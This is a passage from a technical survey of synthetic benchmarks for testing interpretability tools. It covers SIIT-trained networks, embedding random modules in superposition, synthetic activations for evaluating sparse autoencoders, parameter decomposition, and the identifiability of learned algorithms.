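Gupta and colleagues compared IIT and SIIT by training networks for the same 16 tasks with each method. All the networks scored 100% on interchange intervention accuracy. Several unassigned parts of the IIT networks still had large effects on the output, while the typical unassigned part of an SIIT network had no effect on any task. The largest effect in the SIIT networks was 9%, in the network for `frac_prevs`, even though its strictness loss had a weight of 10, the highest they used.

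The assigned parts need checking too. For a task that returns its input, the published figures fit a circuit of two parts, one that changes the output every time and one that never does. A tool that correctly leaves out the inactive part still scores a miss, because that part is in the answer key. A builder can prevent such errors by removing from the key any part that has no effect.

Setting one part at a time to its average (mean ablation) gives much the same result as swapping, but setting it to zero (zero ablation) does not. In 8 of the 16 networks, zeroing some unassigned part changed some of the outputs. In the network that checks brackets, zeroing the median unassigned part changed 75% of the outputs. In the network that detects spam, zeroing an assigned part changed nothing, while zeroing an unassigned part changed 10% of the outputs, the reverse of the intended pattern.

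The 3x + 2 network can produce this kind of result. Suppose training makes B always return 2 and C always return 0. Swapping B has no effect because B has the same value on every input, so the strictness loss is zero. B's average is also 2, so mean ablation has no effect either. But setting B to zero lowers the answer for x = 1 from 5 to 3, because B supplies a constant that the calculation needs.

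Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits may not be "entirely true", but point out that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable because it gives a network internal values it never normally has. Most of the unassigned parts with large effects also had small, nearly constant outputs. Gupta and colleagues left the few that did not fit this explanation for later work.

On a less favourable reading, the ground truth is correct only for the kinds of intervention used to create it. A tool based on zero ablation would report B, which does contribute to the output. Marking the tool wrong would penalize it for a choice the builder made in training. A benchmark should therefore state which interventions its ground truth covers and separately score tools that use other kinds.

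Ablating all the unassigned parts together raises a more serious doubt. The table gives the results for five of the tasks.

| Task | Largest effect of mean-ablating one unassigned part | Accuracy after mean-ablating all of them | Accuracy after zeroing all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| `frac_prevs` | 9% | 0% | 13% |
| Check brackets | 0% | 53% | 25% |
| Return the input | 1% | 63% | 63% |
| Remove consecutive duplicates | 0% | 83% | 53% |
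| Detect spam | 0% | 100% | 99.5% |

Gupta and colleagues explain the drops as a side effect of changing many parts at once, which can push a network far from its normal values. This can't fully explain the drops under mean ablation. If every unassigned part always returned the same value, replacing all of them with their averages would change nothing. Some unassigned parts must therefore vary, either between inputs or, if the average also covers positions, between positions.

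Tests of single parts could miss small changes in output that add up. For numerical tasks, Gupta and colleagues count an output as changed only if it moves by 0.05 or more. The `frac_prevs` network has two layers, each with four heads and an MLP, and eight of these ten parts are unassigned. If each of the eight shifted the output by 0.03 in the same direction, no single test would detect it, but the total shift would be 0.24. The measured errors are about this size. After mean ablation of all eight, 29% of the outputs were within 0.1 of the correct value, 84% within 0.25 and 99% within 0.5. Since the correct value is a fraction between 0 and 1, a network that always answered ½ would be within 0.5 every time.

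The later version of SIIT tests for this directly by swapping random groups of unassigned parts. But it can only sample the possible groups, because eight unassigned parts form 255 groups and 30 form more than a billion.

### How closely they resemble ordinary networks

Gupta and colleagues compared the first-layer MLP's output weight matrix across `frac_prevs` networks made in different ways. They also added IIT networks to their ACDC comparison of compiled, retrained and ordinary networks. The table shows the difference in weights as a KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. It also shows the correlation in accuracy across many ACDC settings, averaged over five tasks.

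| Network | Difference in weights from an ordinary network | Correlation with an ordinary network under ACDC |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled with Tracr | 6.87 | 0.57 |
| Trained with SIIT | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Trained with IIT | 0.12 | 0.86 |

Training accounts for nearly all the gain in realism. IIT networks score slightly better than SIIT networks, perhaps because the strictness loss creates idle parts, which ordinary networks don't have. Gupta and colleagues consider the difference too small to support a firm claim. More realistic weights are also of little use if the network doesn't follow the chosen program.

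For these comparisons, Gupta and colleagues made all the networks the same size as the compiled ones, so they tested SIIT without the spare heads that InterpBench's networks have. Networks with similar weight distributions may also behave differently under some tools. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in their SIIT networks were very small, possibly because training had continued until the networks made no errors. Small gradients alone could make tools that use gradients to estimate which connections matter do worse on these networks than on ordinary ones. The SIIT networks also lack layer normalization, a limitation inherited from Tracr.

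Training with SIIT also gives the builder less ground truth than compiling does. SIIT constrains a head as a whole, so the builder doesn't know how the head's computation is split between where it reads and what it copies. Training sets the directions that represent each value, so the builder doesn't know those either.

### Programs that fail to train

Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, wanted more networks so that they could train a circuit finder on some and test it on others. They applied SIIT to 30 more programs from TracrBench, then reloaded each trained network from its saved weights and checked whether it reproduced the program's behaviour on inputs held out from training. Twenty-one networks failed this check and one program didn't compile within the time limit, which left 8 of the 30.

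The check tests only behaviour, so the 21 networks failed it regardless of which parts produced their outputs. Showing that a network follows its program internally also requires the two intervention measures. Published networks are worth checking too, since Tan and colleagues found that one of InterpBench's released networks was defective.

If training took as long as it did for InterpBench, each usable network required between about 4 and 29 hours of processor time, including failed attempts. Gupta writes in retrospect that getting SIIT to work even on Tracr programs took far too long and that the method doesn't scale. He calls the work "completely useless", partly because AI systems have since become so much larger. That is too harsh for a benchmark of small circuits, which can be useful without scaling, but the scaling problem does matter for anyone who hopes to train a large language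 model this way.

The yield of 8 in 30 may be lower than the yield for TracrBench as a whole. InterpBench already contained 59 of TracrBench's 121 programs, so the 30 new candidates probably came from the remaining 62, and Gupta and colleagues may have already tried some of those without success.

The programs included in InterpBench are noticeably simpler than the collection they came from. At least 39 of the 59 (about two thirds) apply a fixed rule to each element separately, compared with about four in ten of TracrBench's test tasks. Difficulty in training would favor such programs, because they don't require the network to move information between positions, but Gupta and colleagues may have had other reasons for leaving programs out.

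Many of these tasks test a circuit finder in the same way. Cubing a number and taking its cosine are different functions, but a single MLP can compute either. Tan and colleagues set aside 48 InterpBench networks because each had the same circuit as one of eight others, so the 83 working RASP networks contain at most 35 different circuits.

Testing a tool only on programs that networks learn to follow can make the tool look better than it is. Suppose a builder writes ten programs at each of depths 2, 3 and 4, and training succeeds for six at depth 2, two at depth 3 and none at depth 4. A tool that finds 90% of circuits at depth 2, 50% at depth 3 and 10% at depth 4 would average 50% across all thirty programs. On the eight for which training succeeded, it would average (6 × 90% + 2 × 50%)/8 = 80%.

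Some selection for trainable programs may be acceptable. Ordinary networks can only contain algorithms that gradient descent can find, so a program that is hard to train may be a poor model of what happens inside them. But SIIT also requires the program to fit a particular set of heads and MLPs, and a network may fail to learn it there even if it could learn the same algorithm in other components. Results also vary so much with the random start that a single failed run is weak evidence that a program can't be trained.

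A builder should try several random starts and a different map before discarding a program, and publish the number of attempts and successes at each level of difficulty. The compiled versions of discarded programs are still useful, because the builder can run a tool on the compiled networks for both the kept and the discarded programs. If the tool does much worse on the discarded ones, its score on the trained networks is probably too high.

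## Combining several functions or random modules in one network

A network that runs one small program hardly tests whether a tool can separate overlapping computations. Tools need to do this in language models, which use the same neurons for many computations. To create overlap, a builder can train several known circuits into the same components, or calculate the weights of a large network so that it contains hundreds of small networks. Some tools, such as sparse autoencoders, only read activations, so a builder can test them without a network by generating activations from a list of known features.

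### Training several circuits into one MLP

Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2024) used SIIT to train transformers in which several known circuits run through the same MLP. They hoped to produce polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. They chose four tasks, each with an answer at every position.

| Task | Example |
|---|---|
| Say whether the brackets so far are balanced | "(())" gives no, no, no, yes |
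| Say whether there are more opening than closing brackets so far | "())" gives yes, no, no |
| Blank out consecutive duplicates | a a b c c a becomes a _ b c _ a |
| Blank out any letter that has appeared before | a a b c c a b c becomes a _ b c _ _ _ _ |

Each task has a hand-designed circuit, with each step assigned to one attention head or MLP. Each circuit was first trained in its own transformer to check that gradient descent could learn it. In the combined network, the circuits have separate heads but share MLPs. A token at the start of the input indicates which task to do, and an extra head reads it.

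An interchange intervention between tasks can make the required output depend on a random choice that the network never sees. Suppose the base is a string of letters and the source is a string of brackets. If the swap changes the task, the program has to check whether the letters are balanced. Each task numbers its tokens separately, so tokens 2 and 3 are brackets in one task and the letters a and b in the other. Token 4, the letter c, has no counterpart among the brackets, so Anders and Garriga-Alonso replace it with a random bracket. Swapping only between inputs for the same task would avoid this, but then no swap would change the task, and training could not assign reading the task token to a particular head.

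Random strings of brackets are almost never balanced, so a network can score about 99% by always answering "no", and swaps rarely change the answer. Anders and Garriga-Alonso therefore added balanced strings to the training data, along with strings that fail in only one way, such as having equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. They also used the same input length for every task, because a simple average over tokens gives tasks with longer inputs more weight in training. If one task has 10 tokens per input and another has 15, the longer task gets 60% of the weight.

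Anders and Garriga-Alonso released the trained networks but did not test whether the neurons had become polysemantic, and they ran out of time to train sparse autoencoders on the networks. There are two reasons to doubt that the neurons are polysemantic. Four tasks may not provide enough features for superposition unless the residual stream is very small. The two bracket tasks also depend on the same number, the count of opening brackets minus the count of closing ones. A shared MLP could compute this number once for both tasks, and a neuron that encoded it would have a single meaning.

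Even a clear result would be hard to interpret. Anders and Garriga-Alonso point out that if a sparse autoencoder failed to find the expected features, the fault could lie with the autoencoder or with the network's training. As in other SIIT networks, the builder doesn't know which directions inside a shared MLP belong to which task. Anders and Garriga-Alonso considered assigning each task to chosen directions, but wanted any overlap to arise naturally.

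### Embedding many small networks in a large one

A builder who calculates the weights can control the overlap exactly. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel et al., 2024) describes networks with $d$ neurons per layer that emulate logical circuits of width about $d^{1.5}$, with extra layers to correct errors. *Circuits in Superposition* (Bushnaq and Mendel, 2024) extends the idea from logic gates to small neural networks. Its error calculations for networks with several layers were wrong, and *Circuits in Superposition 2* gives a corrected construction.

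The construction starts with T small MLPs, or modules, each with d neurons per layer. It embeds them all in one large MLP with D neurons per layer, where D is less than Td, so the modules have to share neurons. On any input, at most z modules are active, and the others should output zero. The builder proceeds as follows:

1. Divide each layer of the large network into d groups of D/d neurons. The first group holds the first neuron of every module, the second group holds the second neuron, and so on.
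2. Within each group, assign S neurons to each module, so that no two modules share more than one.
3. Shuffle the assignments from layer to layer, so that a module doesn't keep sharing neurons with the same neighbours.
4. Calculate the large network's weights from those of the modules.

If $w_t^l$ is the weight matrix of module t in layer l, the large network's weight matrix from the second layer onwards is

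$$W^l = \sum_{t} E_t^l \, w_t^l \, U_t^{l-1}.$$

The matrices apply from right to left. First, $U_t^{l-1}$ recovers each of the module's values by averaging over the $S$ neurons that hold it. The module's own weights then act on these values, and $E_t^l$ copies the results to the neurons assigned to the module in layer $l$.

The averages are only approximately right. Suppose S is 3, module A uses neurons 1, 2 and 3, and module B uses neurons 3, 4 and 5. If only A is active, with a value of 0.9, neurons 1 to 3 hold 0.9 and the others hold 0. The average for A is correctly 0.9, but the average for B is (0.9 + 0 + 0)/3 = 0.3 instead of 0. If the modules shared two neurons, B's average would be 0.6.

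This leak causes most of its error in the next layer. B's weights remain in the large network even when B is inactive, so they act on the 0.3 and write the result to B's neurons. Active modules use some of those neurons and receive the result as noise. Hundreds of inactive modules can add such noise. If nothing stopped it, the error would grow by a factor of about $\sqrt{Td/D}$ per layer, which is more than 1 whenever modules have to share neurons.

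The construction therefore requires inactive modules to ignore small inputs. A module whose ReLUs have a suitable threshold turns a small leak back into 0. With this protection, the typical errors, leaving out constant factors, are

$$\text{inactive module: } \sqrt{\frac{zd}{D}}, \qquad \text{active module, layer } l \ge 2\text{: } \sqrt{(l-1)\,\frac{zTd^2}{D^2}}.$$

### A test with 557 rotations

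*Rotations in Superposition* tests the construction with modules that rotate a pair of numbers by a randomly chosen angle. Each module also has a switch. If the switch is 1, the module rotates its pair in every layer, and if the switch is 0, it outputs zero. The main test embeds 557 modules of width 4 in a network of width 1,000, where only 250 would fit without sharing neurons. Each module neuron has six copies (S = 6).

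The table gives the errors that the formulas predict for this network. The formulas omit constant factors, so comparisons between entries are more informative than the values.

| Active modules | Inactive module | Active module, layer 2 | Active module, layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.33 |

The measured errors grew faster. A module with an error of 1 or more does no better than guessing the average. The average error stayed below 1 for four of the five rotations with one active module, but for only three with more. All 557 modules stayed below 1 for two rotations when one was active, and for only one rotation when two were active. With three active, at least one module reached an error of at least 1 on the first rotation.

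The switches explain much of this. In each layer, a module updates its switch value α to

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(2\alpha - 0.5) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2\alpha - 1.5),$$

which is 0 for any α up to 0.25 and 1 for any α from 0.75 upwards. An active module that shares a neuron with an inactive one raises the inactive module's switch from 0 to 1/6, or about 0.17, and the next update resets it to 0. Two active neighbours can raise it to 1/3, which the update turns into 0.17 instead of 0. In this network, two modules share a neuron about 13% of the time, so with two active modules, about ten of the 555 inactive ones should have both as neighbours. These modules partly switch on and leak into others, which may then switch on too. *Rotations in Superposition* compares the result to a seizure.

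### Random modules as ground truth

A builder can make such a network harder to analyse by adding modules, making them wider or deeper, or letting more of them run at once. These changes also increase the errors. *Circuits in Superposition 2* estimates the largest number of modules that can work reliably as

$$T_{\max} \approx \frac{D^2}{z^2 d^2},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. Doubling the width of the modules therefore reduces their number to a quarter, as does doubling the number active at once. A network can store far more features than this if it never computes with them, because storage capacity grows exponentially with D.

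The formula overestimates how many modules small networks can hold. In the rotation experiments, the error predictions worked when $T(d/D)^2$ was below about 0.004. For modules of width 4 in a network of width 1,000, this limit allows 250 modules, the same number that would fit without sharing. At a width of 10,000, it would allow 25,000 modules, ten times as many as would fit without sharing, but each layer would need 100 million weights. If only one module is ever active, a construction by Gibson (2025), which *Compressed computation under L loss is likely computation in superposition* describes, avoids errors altogether.

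Depth makes the task harder for the tool as well as for the network. Since the neuron assignments change in every layer, the tool has to work out which group of neurons in one layer continues the computation of a group in the layer before. If one module takes another's output as its input, the tool also has to recover that connection. *Circuits in Superposition 2* warns that its capacity estimate may not hold for connected modules, so the builder would have to measure the errors directly.

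Unlike a rotation, a module with random weights has no simple description. The shortest accurate account of it may be the weights themselves, so it would make little sense to ask a tool to describe it in a sentence or write a readable program for it. The ground truth is instead the boundaries between modules and the wiring that connects them. Some functions in FIND also have no short formula because a language model computes them, but here the builder knows every weight. Random modules also don't appear in textbooks, so a tool built on a language model can't recognize them from there.

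The builder can compare a tool's answer directly with $E_t^l w_t^l U_t^{l-1}$, module t's share of the large network's weights. The score should ignore irrelevant differences, such as the order in which the tool lists the modules. The builder should also vary which modules are active together, because a tool could reasonably report two modules that always run on the same inputs as one larger module. The answer key should leave out any module whose errors are so large that it no longer computes its intended function.

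There is only limited evidence that trained networks work this way. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) reports that a later study led by Adler found one of the paper's proposed mechanisms in small, ordinarily trained networks. *Compressed Computation* (2025) notes that the theoretical constructions generally rely on sparse weights, most of them near zero, and instead studies a toy model with dense circuits. Whether a network learns sparse weights may depend on how many layers it has. In preliminary experiments for *Circuits in Superposition 2*, one-layer toy models did not learn sparse weights until the experimenter added noise to their inputs to imitate the output of earlier layers.

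Language models may also be less crowded than the rotation network. In *Rotations in Superposition*, Bushnaq reports early results from decomposing the weights of models such as GPT-2 small. The number of components of the simplest kind rarely exceeded the number of neurons in a layer. If that holds up, a tool that fails on a very crowded synthetic network could still be useful on a language model.

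### Generating activations from known features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) converts an activation vector into a longer list of numbers, called latents, then rebuilds the vector by multiplying each latent by a direction and adding the results. Training makes the rebuilt vector as close as possible to the original while keeping most latents at zero. Researchers hope each direction will match one of the network's features.

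An SAE needs only activations, so a builder can choose the features first and generate the activations from them:

$$a = \sum_{i} c_i d_i.$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $c_i$ is its strength, which is zero for most features on any given sample. The builder knows each feature's direction and when it is active, which is what an SAE is supposed to find.

An SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding the features. Suppose three features in two dimensions point at 0°, 120° and 240°, and an SAE has learned the directions 60°, 180° and 300°. If only the first feature is active, with strength 2, the activation is (2, 0). The SAE can reconstruct it exactly by adding 2 times its 60° direction to 2 times its 300° direction, although none of its directions matches a feature. This solution uses two active latents instead of the one that the correct solution needs, so a strict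 limit of one active latent would rule it out.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found the same problem on a larger scale. They generated activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They trained four kinds of SAE with the correct number of latents and the correct target for how many should be active. They measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for always guessing the average.

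When all features were equally common, three of the four SAEs reached an explained variance of about 0.67 but recovered almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, learned a close match (a cosine similarity above 0.8) for only 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them. TopK keeps a fixed number of latents for every sample, whereas BatchTopK sets the limit across a batch. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's stricter limit leaves less room for alternative solutions.

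In another, more realistic setting, some features were much more common than others. All four SAEs had an explained variance of about 0.71, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. This is partly because the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all the times a feature is active, so an SAE can rebuild much of the data without learning the rest.

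Korznikov and colleagues then tested whether SAEs for real language models have a similar problem. They compared normal SAEs with versions that had some weights kept at or near their random starting values. The restricted versions scored almost as high on a standard test of interpretability (0.87 compared with 0.90) and marginally higher on a test of editing the model's behaviour (0.73 compared with 0.72). Good scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the true features, although the result doesn't prove that the normal SAEs missed them.

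### SynthSAEBench

Features in language models are probably not independent random directions. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses a more structured set of 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Of these, 10,880 are arranged in 128 trees. A feature in a tree can be active only if its parent is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog", and two features with the same parent can't be active together. Some features also tend to occur together, and the most common ones are active hundreds of times as often as the rarest.

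Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training SAEs with only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. An SAE of this size can't represent every feature separately, so they measure how reliably each latent detects its best-matching feature, using the F1 score. This score combines precision (how often the feature is present when the latent is active) and recall (how often the latent is active when the feature is present). The best SAEs scored about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with the correct labels for the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974, so the SAEs missed information that was available to them.

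Matryoshka SAEs, which are trained to reconstruct the activations from their first few latents alone as well as from the full set, recovered the features most accurately but reconstructed the activations poorly. Matching pursuit SAEs, which select latents one at a time, had the opposite result. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs reconstructed the activations even better but recovered the features less accurately. The SAEs appear to have exploited accidental overlaps between features.

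These results match several findings on language models. In those studies, too, Matryoshka SAEs do well on tests of feature quality despite poor reconstruction, while matching pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but do poorly on those tests. SAEs detect concepts less reliably than classifiers trained for the purpose, and letting more latents be active raises recall but lowers precision. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs perform about equally well in both settings. This agreement is good evidence that SynthSAEBench can help compare designs, but weaker evidence that language models have features like the benchmark's, because different sets of features could produce the same pattern.

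The choice of synthetic data affects the results. Matryoshka SAEs performed best on SynthSAEBench but were among the SAEs that recovered only 7–9% of the features in the test by Korznikov and colleagues. The trees can't easily explain the difference, because Matryoshka SAEs stayed ahead when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied their depth. The studies also used different numbers of latents and different measures of success. A builder should therefore try several kinds of synthetic data before concluding that one design is better than another.

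Researchers can also use known features to test the measures they use to evaluate SAEs on language models. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench and added a perfect one built from the true features, along with several deliberately damaged ones. He then checked whether common measures gave better SAEs higher scores. One measure, which removes the latents linked to a misleading association, gave worse SAEs higher scores when it removed many latents at once. Based on this test and others on language models, Chanin recommends abandoning two of the six measures he examined. The most reliable measure tests how well a few latents can classify inputs across 113 datasets.

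Synthetic activations involve no program or circuit, and no output that a feature could affect, so they can't test whether a tool has found features that the network uses. Generating them also means assuming that every feature is a direction, which may be false for some concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly they are correlated. But if an SAE fails even when its assumptions hold, false assumptions can't have caused the failure.

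### Testing methods that take weights apart

Parameter decomposition is an alternative to SAEs that splits a network's weights into components, each of which should carry out one mechanism. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version called attribution-based parameter decomposition. It trains the components to add up to the original weights and to be as simple as possible. To keep the number of components needed for any input small, it uses gradients to estimate how much each one affects the output, then trains the most important ones to reproduce the network's output by themselves.

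Braun and colleagues tested the method on three toy models. The first compresses a list of mostly zero inputs into fewer dimensions and then reconstructs it. With five inputs and two dimensions, for example, the weight matrix has five columns:

$$W = (w_1, w_2, w_3, w_4, w_5).$$

The mechanism for the third input should be (0, 0, $w_3$, 0, 0), and the five mechanisms add up to W. The second model computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons, and the third spreads such functions over several layers. The method recovered the expected mechanisms in all three models, with small errors.

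Braun and colleagues trained the toy models in the ordinary way, so the "known" mechanisms are partly inferred from the task, although they also tested a network with hand-written weights. Their method does not break down the biases, the constants that a network adds at each layer. In some experiments, they had to train the components to reproduce the network's internal values, because otherwise the components could have given the right outputs through a different computation. They list the amount of computing the method needs and its sensitivity to settings among the problems still to solve.

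A later method, stochastic parameter decomposition, is less computationally demanding because it builds components from simple pieces, each defined by two vectors. It checks whether a piece is unnecessary on a given input by removing random amounts of several pieces at once. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) reports that researchers have used parameter decomposition to find induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, in a small transformer trained on a toy task. But random removals can miss serious errors. Suppose one piece adds 0.5 to an output and another subtracts 0.5. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, and removing a random fraction of each changes it by only 0.17 on average, but removing just one changes it by 0.5.

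Bushnaq and colleagues therefore developed adversarial parameter decomposition, which searches for the removals that do the most damage. They applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. Many of the pieces had a clear role, including some that spanned several attention heads, and the researchers used what they learned to edit how the model predicts emotions. These checks are useful, but they can't show how many mechanisms the method missed or combined incorrectly, because nobody knows the model's true mechanisms.

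The toy models have known mechanisms but are very small. A network with hundreds of embedded random modules would be a harder test, also with a known answer. With 557 modules of width 4, a perfect decomposition could need up to 2,228 simple pieces per layer. The builder could check whether the method had found the correct pieces and grouped them into the right modules.

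## When the task is known but the learned algorithm is not

The easiest way to obtain a network for a generated program is to run the program on many inputs and train a network on the resulting input-output pairs. This requires no compiler, no map from variables to components and no extra losses. Only the task is artificial, so the weights are as realistic as those of any small network.

The drawback is that the builder loses most of the ground truth. Ordinary training rewards a network only for its outputs, so the network may learn any method that produces them. The program that generated the training data is only a hypothesis about the network's algorithm. It can easily be wrong, as it would have been for the small transformer that learned modular addition with a Fourier transform. The program may not even describe the network's behaviour exactly. If the network is right on 95% of inputs,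 a tool that reports the program will be wrong about the other 5%.

To test the hypothesis about the learned algorithm, the builder needs evidence that rules out the alternatives. An explanation is identifiable if the available evidence singles it out. The term comes from statistics, where a parameter is identifiable if the data can determine its value under the model's assumptions. Outputs alone cannot identify an algorithm because different algorithms can produce the same outputs. Interventions provide more evidence, but often not enough to identify the algorithm.

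### Counting the explanations of small networks

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to search exhaustively to check how many explanations pass the usual tests. One network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. A program can build XOR from simpler operations, for example as "(A or B) and not (A and B)". A full explanation must specify which operations the network uses and which neurons carry them out.

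Méloux and colleagues searched in two directions. Starting from circuits, they tried every subset of neurons and connections and kept those that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then went through each circuit layer by layer and listed every logic operation that fitted each neuron. An operation fitted if the neuron's activations fell into separate ranges when the operation was true and when it was false. Starting from algorithms, they took a formula for XOR, tried assigning its intermediate steps to every possible group of neurons, and kept the assignments with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%.

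In the XOR network, 85 circuits passed, with an average of about 536 valid interpretations each and 45,543 in all. When Méloux and colleagues started with formulas instead of circuits, they tried only two, but both passed, with 159 valid assignments between them.

They repeated the search on many networks trained on simple logic functions. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid assignment, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. If anything, these counts are too low, because the search skipped the largest circuits and matched each operation in a circuit to a single neuron.

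A larger network, trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, was too big to search completely, but its last few layers, with only ten neurons in total, contained 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into any of these, so the whole network has at least 3,209 valid circuits if the earlier layers contain one, and none if they don't.

The counts exaggerate the disagreement between explanations. The test doesn't require circuits to be minimal, so two of the 85 circuits may differ only by a connection that neither needs. Some formulas also differ only in their labels. For one network, Méloux and colleagues list every valid assignment and find at least one for four of the 56 formulas they tried. The simplest two are "(A or B) and not (A and B)" and "not ((A and B) or not (A or B))". Both use the same neurons for their steps. The second swaps "true"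 and "false" in the labels, so a neuron that stands for "not (A and B)" in the first stands for "A and B" in the second. The other two add a redundant step. The location of "A or B" is more ambiguous, because either of two neurons can hold it.

Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the smallest circuit would solve the problem, since a completely different explanation might need just one more neuron. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out, as the strictness loss in SIIT does. Training networks on several logic functions at once also reduced the number of explanations, although the improvement stopped at about four functions.

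A benchmark needs an answer key, and if the key lists only one of several equally valid explanations, the benchmark will mark correct tools wrong. Uniqueness may not matter to someone who wants to edit a model, as long as the explanation lets them predict and control the network.

### Chains and branches

Some programs can't be told apart by swapping their intermediate values, no matter how many swaps the experimenter makes. For example, the modulo-5 programs "add 1, then double" and "double, then add 2" both compute 2x+2. The table shows a swap with a base input of 3 and a source input of 0.

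| | Add 1, then double | Double, then add 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Middle value on the base | 4 | 1 |
| Middle value on the source | 1 | 0 |
| Ordinary output on the base | 3 | 3 |
| Output after swapping the middle value | 2 | 2 |

After the swap, both programs return 2, which is their ordinary output on the source. The same happens with every other pair of inputs. If the first step computes m = h(x) and the second computes the output g(m), then replacing m with its value on the source s gives

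$$g(h(s)) = f(s),$$

where f is the function that the whole program computes. The base has no influence, because the middle value is the only thing the second step uses.

A network can pass this test without following either program. It could look up 2x+2 in a single step and carry the answer forward. Swapping the vector that holds the answer would still give the source's output. The test shows only that the vector contains everything the output depends on. Adding more steps to the chain doesn't change this, since swapping any intermediate value still gives the source's output.

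The two programs may not be different algorithms once they are inside a network. Both have five possible middle values, one for each input, and differ only in the numbers assigned to them. Tracr would merge the two steps of either program into one lookup table and produce the same network for both. The numbers could matter if the network encoded them the same way throughout. If the middle vector for input 3 matched the input vector for 4, that would suggest that the network had added 1. That evidence would come from examining the encoding, since swaps alone cannot provide it.

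The three-number programs (a+b)+c and a+(b+c) are different because they branch. In each, the last step combines the middle value with a number that the swap leaves alone. With subscripts for source and base, swapping the middle value gives

$$(a_s + b_s) + c_b \qquad \text{or} \qquad a_b + (b_s + c_s).$$

These are equal only if a and c change by the same amount, modulo 5, from the base to the source, so most pairs of inputs distinguish the programs.

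Branching shows which inputs the network groups, but not the exact value it stores. A network that computes a+b+1 and later adds c−1 would pass every test that (a+b)+c passes. An answer key should therefore accept any one-to-one relabelling of an intermediate value, unless the test also covers how the network encodes numbers.

A program with only one input can also branch if it uses that input twice. For example, x(x+1) and x²+x compute the same function, and both output 2 modulo 5 on the base input 1 and the source input 3. Replacing the base value of x+1 with its source value in the first program gives 1 × 4 = 4. Doing the same with x² in the second program gives 9 + 1 = 10, or 0 modulo 5.

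A builder who wants to test claims about algorithms should therefore choose tasks in which each intermediate value is later combined with something that the swap leaves unchanged. The builder can easily check this before training any network by writing down the plausible programs for a task, applying every swap to each of them, and comparing the results. If two programs always agree, the builder can drop the task or accept both answers. Many existing tasks would fail this check, including the InterpBench programs that only apply a fixed rule to each element. These can test where a network applies the rule but reveal little about the order of any steps within it.

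### Mappings flexible enough to fit any program

In the examples so far, each variable occupied particular neurons, but in many networks a variable is probably spread over a whole layer. Interpretability researchers therefore use an alignment map, a reversible transformation that turns a layer's activations into new coordinates, some of which stand for the variable. To make a swap, they transform the activations, replace those coordinates with the ones from the source, and transform the result back. Distributed alignment search trains the map to make the network's outputs after each swap match the program's. The map is usually a rotation, which is linear.

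Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test becomes empty if the map can be any reversible function. Under five assumptions, some map perfectly aligns the network with any program for the task:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. Every layer keeps all the information about the input.
3. Every layer has activations that would produce each possible output.
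4. The network has enough room to fit the program's steps in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

The (a+b)+c network shows roughly why. Suppose a tool reports that one of the network's layers holds b+c. Suppose also that the layer's activations still contain a, b and c. If the tool's claim is right, replacing b+c for the base (1,2,3) with b+c for the source (4,1,0) should change the output to 1+1=2. A flexible map can itself calculate b+c from the activations and, after the swap, convert the new coordinates into activations that make the rest of the network output 2. The claim then passes the test even though the network never adds b and c. Branching protects against this mistake only if the map is too simple to do the calculation.

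Sutter and colleagues also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. They used a small network that decides whether two comparisons agree, (x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄). With linear maps, accuracy fell sharply in the third layer, which suggested that the two comparisons were no longer available there in a simple form. Non-linear maps were nearly perfectly accurate in every layer, and the most complex ones exceeded 80% accuracy even on a network with random weights.

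The results for language models were more extreme. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters and a simple program for indirect object identification, whose one internal variable records which of the two names is repeated. Non-linear maps aligned the program perfectly with untrained models of every size. They also aligned it well with the trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learn the task.

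A map that exists in theory may still be hard to find. One program for the comparison task only copies the first argument before working out the answer. None of the maps reached much more than 50% with this program, and further experiments suggested that the non-linear map was too small.

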